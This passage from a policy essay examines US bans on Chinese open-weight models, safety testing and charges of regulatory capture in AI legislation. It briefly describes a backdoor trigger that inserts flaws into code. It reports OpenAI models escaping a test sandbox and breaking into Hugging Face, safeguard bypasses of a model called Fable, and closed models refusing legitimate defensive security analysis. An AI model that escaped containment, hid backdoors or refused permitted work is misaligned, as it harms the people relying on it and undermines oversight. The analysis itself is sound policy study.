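The American government can't recall weights that people have copied, and its legal powers over downloads are limited. Stout points out that an Entity List designation restricts exports to the listed company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its public files. This contradicts Axios' description of a listing as effectively cutting off access. The main law on economic sanctions also exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout opposes a ban, but this part of his argument relies on law that a court could apply to K3.

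Hosting is easier to control, because most honest users of a model as large as K3 need a cloud company to run it. The government could also use sanctions to forbid large hosts from signing the agreement that Moonshot AI requires under K3's licence. The same approach wouldn't work as well on GLM-5.3-Flash, which anyone can host without dealing with Z.ai.

An American ban would therefore affect most law-abiding users of the largest models but few other people. A criminal could still rent a server abroad or download the weights from another site.

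The government could also get much of the effect of a ban without imposing one, as Ball predicted. A bank that reads an official warning about back doors may drop a Chinese model to avoid explaining itself to a regulator. Stout calls this protectionism without the usual burden of proof, since an agency that only hints at a danger doesn't have to defend a finding in court.

### What a ban would cost and who would gain

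A startup that processes 100 billion tokens a year, nine-tenths of them input, would pay $420,000 a year at K3's list price. If a ban had forced it to use Fable 5 in July, it would have paid $1.4 million a year. By November, it could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and paid $280,000 a year, if that model was good enough.

The direct loss from a ban therefore depends on what other models are for sale, and cheap closed models have reduced it. But OpenAI cut its prices while Chinese competitors were available, and it might have cut them less if those competitors had been banned.

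Some users would find it harder to switch. A company like Cursor, which builds its own models from open ones, needs weights it can retrain, and no API provides them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models in ways closed labs don't allow. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo have since given Americans better domestic alternatives, though neither is as strong as K3.1 Pro.

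The worked example with the $3 billion model shows how much a ban could be worth to a closed lab. The lab has a four-month lead, and its margin then falls from $500 million a month to $100 million. Suppose American customers provide 60% of the margin and a ban keeps all of them paying as before. The later margin would then be

0.6 × $500 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $340 million a month

Over the remaining eight months, the ban would add $1.92 billion and turn a loss of $200 million into a profit of $1.72 billion. The lab would gain much less if, as is likely, another American company offered an equally good model. But the possible gain is large enough to justify suspicion when a closed lab calls for restrictions, though it proves nothing about what any lab has asked for.

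### Security and trade arguments

The best security argument for limits on Chinese models is that a developer could train a model to act normally until it sees a certain phrase, and then to insert a flaw into the code it is writing. A customer who has the weights can test the model, but may never try that phrase. This is a good reason to keep models from a rival state out of weapons systems, power grids and sensitive government work, but a weak reason to stop a shop from using K3 to write product descriptions.

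Misuse by attackers is also a serious danger, but a domestic ban would do little to prevent it. Lambert argues that a ban could make Americans less safe, since attackers abroad would use unrestricted Chinese models while American defenders had only closed models that refuse some security work. Sacks passed on a report that K3 had completed a defensive task that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Mowshowitz answered that any filter strict enough to stop attackers will also block some harmless requests. Anthropic can loosen restrictions for approved security teams, but many smaller organisations don't have that access.

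Experts disagreed about how dangerous K3 was, but Mowshowitz and Lambert both opposed a ban. Mowshowitz found no sign of explicit safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking. He estimated a 10% chance that people would regret its release and a 2% chance that it was a rather serious mistake. Lambert thought that even publishing Claude Mythos would have done relatively minor harm at that point, though he expected later models to be more dangerous. These are personal judgements, and no published biology test could settle the matter.

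Some commentators instead compared free Chinese models to dumping, a trade practice in which a company sells below cost abroad until its competitors fail and then raises its prices. That is hard to do with open weights, because Moonshot AI can't later charge more for a model that people have already downloaded. It could stop publishing new models once its rivals had failed, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not close to failing. K3's API price also doesn't look much like dumping, although outsiders can't tell whether it covers Moonshot AI's costs.

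The evidence supports limits on particular uses much better than a general ban. A rule for government systems and critical infrastructure addresses the risk of hidden behaviour, and the government can enforce it because it knows who runs those systems. It would also take fewer customers from open-weight developers than a ban would, as long as officials said clearly which uses it covered.

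## Safety legislation and the charge of regulatory capture

A safety law could protect American labs from competition less openly than a ban on Chinese models would, by setting a standard that closed labs can meet and open-weight developers can't. Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Two months later, safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint, that a federal bill Anthropic had been circulating was too weak.

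### Why companies support regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" it governs. Companies can use the state's power to win subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. A few companies each stand to gain a lot, so they pay for lobbyists. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses too little to organise against the regulation.

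One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, for which trucks competed less. Open-weight models are a substitute for a closed lab's API, much as trucks were for railways.

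Bruce Yandle added moral campaigners to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when the shops closed. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons for a law that also benefited the bootleggers.

Evidence that a lab would profit from a safety law doesn't show that the law is bad, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists wrong about alcohol. One company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, with staff who fear a catastrophe and shareholders who would welcome fewer competitors. Outsiders can't observe motives, so examining the rules a company supports is more useful. The two theories suggest four questions to ask about those rules.

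| Question | A sign of capture |
|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The burden falls mainly on the company's competitors |
| Does the rule fit the stated risk? | It covers harmless rivals or misses dangerous models |
| Would a narrower rule do? | A lighter rule would reduce the risk as much |
| Does the company also back rules that hurt it? | It supports only rules that cost it little |

None of these signs is proof. A company might support an expensive rule because the rule costs its competitors even more.

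Exemptions strongly affect who bears the cost. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.015% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, 2% for one with $500 million, and 20% for one with $50 million. A law that exempts the smaller companies removes most of their disadvantage.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
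| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and used over 10²⁶ operations to train | Safety plan, reasonable care, yearly outside audit | Developers must hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| Massachusetts, milder text, 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None |
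| Massachusetts, stricter text, 2026 | The same | Adds risk reports, yearly audits and frequent outside evaluations | None |
| Anthropic's federal draft, October 2026 | Labs with frontier models | Periodic evaluations by registered outsiders | A court can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Frontier labs | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside labs, waiting periods | The government can block risky training |

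### SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they controlled, so this requirement would not have prevented anyone from publishing weights.

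The duty of care was harder for open-weight developers to meet. If someone fine-tuned a published model for less than $10 million, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified copy wouldn't cause such harm. A closed lab like OpenAI can monitor its customers and cut them off, but Meta could do neither once it had published Llama.

But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the state's power to enforce it before harm occurred, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Google, two of the three leading closed labs, therefore opposed a rule that might have burdened Meta, their main open-weight competitor. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that the closed labs were working together to capture regulation.

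SB 1047 targeted the risk less precisely. Newsom objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not hold them responsible for modified copies of their models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it would formalise what it and many other frontier labs already did. Because the law required so little change from Anthropic, the endorsement is weak evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

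### The two Massachusetts bills

Massachusetts considered going further in July 2026. The milder text, *Senate No. 3178*, resembles SB 53. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or fails to publish a required document, and up to $3 million for later violations.

An amendment, *Senate No. 3224*, would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days and pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own rules. An independent evaluator would also assess the danger of their models at least every 120 days and publish the results. The risk reports would have to cover models that a developer uses internally but doesn't sell, if they are much stronger than those it sells.

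Axios reported that Anthropic backed a version of the bill with regular independent tests, and that some weeks later OpenAI endorsed a milder one without penalties. The Senate's milder text does include penalties, so OpenAI may have endorsed a different draft. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI.

OpenAI warned that frequent evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared Illinois's required yearly audits to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. But the Massachusetts amendment doesn't make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state couldn't use the findings to stop development.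 Any delay would come from the staff and computing time that evaluators need.

The largest labs, including Anthropic, would bear the cost of complying. Anthropic might pay less than the others because it was already publishing a safety policy and detailed reports on its models when it endorsed SB 53. If so, it would gain an advantage over OpenAI and Google, not over open-weight developers.

Neither text exempts open weights, but the leading open models may be too cheap to train to be covered. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold only after

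10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Moonshot AI may have trained K3 on far more text, and reinforcement learning adds to the computing total, but K3 could well be below the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach it. A company like Cursor that fine-tunes someone else's model would count as a frontier developer only if it used that much computing itself.

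This makes the bill poorly suited both to suppressing open models and to addressing catastrophic risk. AISI found that K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5. The bill would apply to Mythos 5 but possibly not to K3.1 Pro, so it could miss a similarly capable model that nobody can withdraw. Lawmakers could correct this gap, because the bill would have the attorney general recommend changes to the threshold every year, with advice from the open-source community and others.

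Established companies have mostly fought such laws. Illinois passed its audit requirement with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, but NetChoice and two other technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. New York lawmakers removed a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry was heavily involved. If audits mainly protected big technology companies from competition, more of those companies would probably want them.

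### Anthropic's federal draft

In June 2026, Amodei called for stronger national rules. He wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and cited Mythos Preview's hacking ability as the clearest evidence. He thought the government should block or reverse the release of frontier models that don't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

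The draft that Politico published on 16 October set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could stop a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would decide.

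Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test the labs' models. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The shutdown of Fable in June supports this, because the Commerce Department needed only a letter to take it off the market. Under the draft, the department would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and a bypass that had turned up mostly minor flaws would probably not have been enough.

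Anthropic would therefore have gained protection against another sudden loss of its best product. But the standard depends on expected harm, not on who holds the weights, so a court would need equally strong evidence to block an open-weight model. That doesn't fit Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules to eliminate its competitors. It fits Stigler's theory better, because an industry can also benefit from rules that are easy on all its members.

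The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Depending on the wording, these could have included the Massachusetts evaluations, which Anthropic had called part of "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic told Stanciuc (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026) that the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. This isn't unusual in federal proposals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A single national standard is also cheaper to follow. Still, the draft weakens the evidence that Anthropic supports rules that hurt it, because it would have replaced some strict state rules with a federal power that the government could rarely use.

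OpenAI moved in the other direction. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory federal requirements for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and said that OpenAI now supported some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. One of them, AB 1864, would require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. This is a good example of a narrower rule, since it would make a biological weapon harder to build whether the builder had help from Claude, K3 or a textbook. It wouldn't reduce the risk from cyberattacks, so it can't replace testing altogether.

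### Can an open-weight model pass a safety test?

In July, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, which seems neutral between open and closed models. Techdirt (2026) objected that mandatory tests can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Exemptions for small developers answer much of this objection. The stricter Massachusetts text would also have the attorney general look for government or shared funding for evaluations, which would help developers just above the threshold.

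Techdirt also argued that testing makes a crackdown on distillation unnecessary, because a test would find dangerous abilities however a model had acquired them. This is a good argument if the aim is to prevent misuse. But Amodei also wants to keep China from catching up, and for that purpose it matters how a model acquired its abilities.

A more serious problem remains even if testing is free. Some tests ask whether a model's safeguards will last, and anyone who has the weights can remove them. Suppose a law measures the risk that remains after safeguards:

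remaining risk = danger without safeguards × share of misuse that the safeguards miss

In a hypothetical example, the law allows a remaining risk of 10, and two models each have a danger of 100 without safeguards. The closed model's safeguards stop 95% of misuse, so its remaining risk is 5 and it passes. Attackers can strip the safeguards from the open model, so its remaining risk is still 100 and it fails. An open model could pass only if its danger without safeguards was 10 or less. The stricter Massachusetts text only requires developers to report this kind of remaining risk publicly. A law that required a low remaining risk before release would effectively ban the strongest open-weight models.

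Such a ban would be worth a lot to a closed lab. The lab with the $3 billion model, for example, loses $200 million without any review. Suppose a review delays its release by a month and the model still retires on the original date.

| Effect on the open-weight rival | Closed lab's result |
|---|---|
| The rival avoids the review | Loss of $700 million |
| The review delays the rival by a month too | Loss of $300 million |
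| The rival can never pass | Profit of $2.5 billion |

The lab would earn the $2.5 billion only if no other closed lab caught up. Even so, the same testing requirement can hurt or benefit the company proposing it, depending on what the test measures.

A test can treat open models more harshly and still be fair, because closed models' safeguards provide some protection. But it would have to count the times those safeguards fail. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards within days of its release. If safeguards stop only 80% of misuse, the closed model in the example has a remaining risk of 20 and fails as well. An evaluator should also consider whether someone could steal the weights, and how the lab itself uses the model without safeguards.

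### Anthropic's reply and possible safe harbours

In reply, Amodei proposed settling the question by testing. In his July post for Anthropic, he also cited research by the company and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer by confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove before publishing the rest.

If this works, an open model could pass by lacking a dangerous ability instead of by refusing to use it. Moonshot AI tried something similar when it reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write attack code before publishing the weights. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, where filtering out biological texts made little difference to how much biology the model knew. Until such methods are reliable, a strict test would probably keep the strongest open models off the market, whatever Amodei intends.

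In his August post on X, Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Rules could do this by judging a release on how much risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would avoid the odd result of an American law stopping Amazon from publishing a model no more dangerous than one Moonshot AI has already released. But it would also allow a series of releases that each add a little risk, which OpenAI's researchers warned about.

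The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress grant this safe harbour only to labs that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Closed labs would have to create competition for themselves in exchange for protection, which is roughly the reverse of regulatory capture. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of testing, though, because the models would still have to pass the evaluation.

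In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers exemptions based on capability the right structure, but doesn't want AI labs to set the thresholds alone. That limit seems to be the most important protection against capture, because a small change to a threshold could decide whether K3 faces the same tests as Claude, and Anthropic has billions of dollars at stake.

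### Evidence on misuse and defence

The case for strict tests depends partly on how much harm open-weight models do. Barry's October report for Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's hacking ability close to the level that had caused alarm when closed models reached it in the spring. An American testing law wouldn't have prevented its release, because Z.ai published the model from China.

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but also that they have alternatives. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not fundamentally new, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those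 it had seen. Restricting open weights might make attacks more expensive, though better security would protect against more of them.

The clearest example of an open model helping defenders began with a failure at a closed lab. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with many of their refusals turned off when the models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, while Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible.

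American closed models then refused to analyse the attacker's code. Hugging Face's investigators instead used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web. Anthropic approves security teams for Mythos in advance, which doesn't help an organisation that is attacked before it has applied, but anyone can keep an open model ready.

This is only one case, and GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed models when it came out. The case supports keeping moderately capable models available for download, which Amodei also favours, but it is weaker evidence that publishing the strongest models would help defenders more than attackers.

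### Slowing down with competitors close behind

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes limits that would hurt Anthropic more directly than the earlier bills. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, although Amodei opposes a general pause. When he published the plan, Anthropic had one of the two strongest models on sale, so it had as much to lose from waiting as any other lab.

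The waiting period fits the stated risk well, because Amodei worries that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can check the results. The waiting period applies to how a lab uses its model for research, so the lab could presumably keep selling the model in the meantime. If Amodei still holds his July position, open models would face the same rules as closed ones once they were capable enough.

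A leading lab that waits loses some of its lead over labs that don't. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of Moonshot AI and waits two months before each new generation of models. If Moonshot AI continues at its old pace, the lead falls to two months after one generation and to nothing after two. In practice Moonshot AI would probably slow down somewhat too, since it would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American ideas to copy. But the lead would still shrink, which would reduce both Anthropic's profit and the safety benefit of waiting.

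LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concludes that any practical plan for pacing AI needs a policy on China, because otherwise the danger would just come from Chinese models. It describes two options, slowing China's development or making a deal with its government. Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, included both. It combined his existing proposals on chips and distillation with tighter security at American labs and a negotiated ban on certain dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons.

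This makes sincerity very hard to judge. A lab that wants to slow down has to ask for limits on its foreign competitors, but so would a lab that only wants to hold them back. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it refused to support restrictions on China unless they came with binding limits on itself. So far, the restrictions on China have advanced much further. By early December the House's defence bill contained the chip measures that Anthropic supported, while the waiting period was only a proposal. Congress decides what to pass, so this doesn't show bad faith, but Anthropic may benefit from the plan well before it has to slow down.

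### Political costs and gains

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, although Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's call in September to slow down. In August, Sacks had objected that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting for approval while China continued without such rules. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison helps counter the claim that all regulation destroys competition, but opening a restaurant is cheap, and only a few companies can train a frontier model even without regulation.

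Amodei replied to Sacks and his allies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The Massachusetts bill supports this claim, since it places most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

Both sides have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic employees also gave over $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while lawmakers there were considering the safety bill, as Beale reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*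 (2026). These personal gifts are comparatively small, and they don't show that the company organised them. Anthropic paid for MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a poll that appeared four days before the state Senate passed its bill.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Transformer doubted that AI as an issue had decided many votes outside local contests, so Anthropic's donation probably deserves little credit.

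Anthropic's campaign has lost it goodwill among developers who support open models. Axios attributed some of the bad feeling to Anthropic's style, which is more openly confrontational than OpenAI's. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of 37 organisations to promote open models for security work, and Anthropic didn't join. The leaked bill then angered people who had seen Anthropic as an ally on safety. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. Anthropic's revenue figures still give no sign that distrust has driven many customers away.

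Anthropic's work in Massachusetts may also achieve little. The state House voted 148 to 2 for its version of the bill, which has no AI provisions, as Mendelsohn explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). In early December, negotiators from the two chambers were still trying to agree on a joint text. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse.
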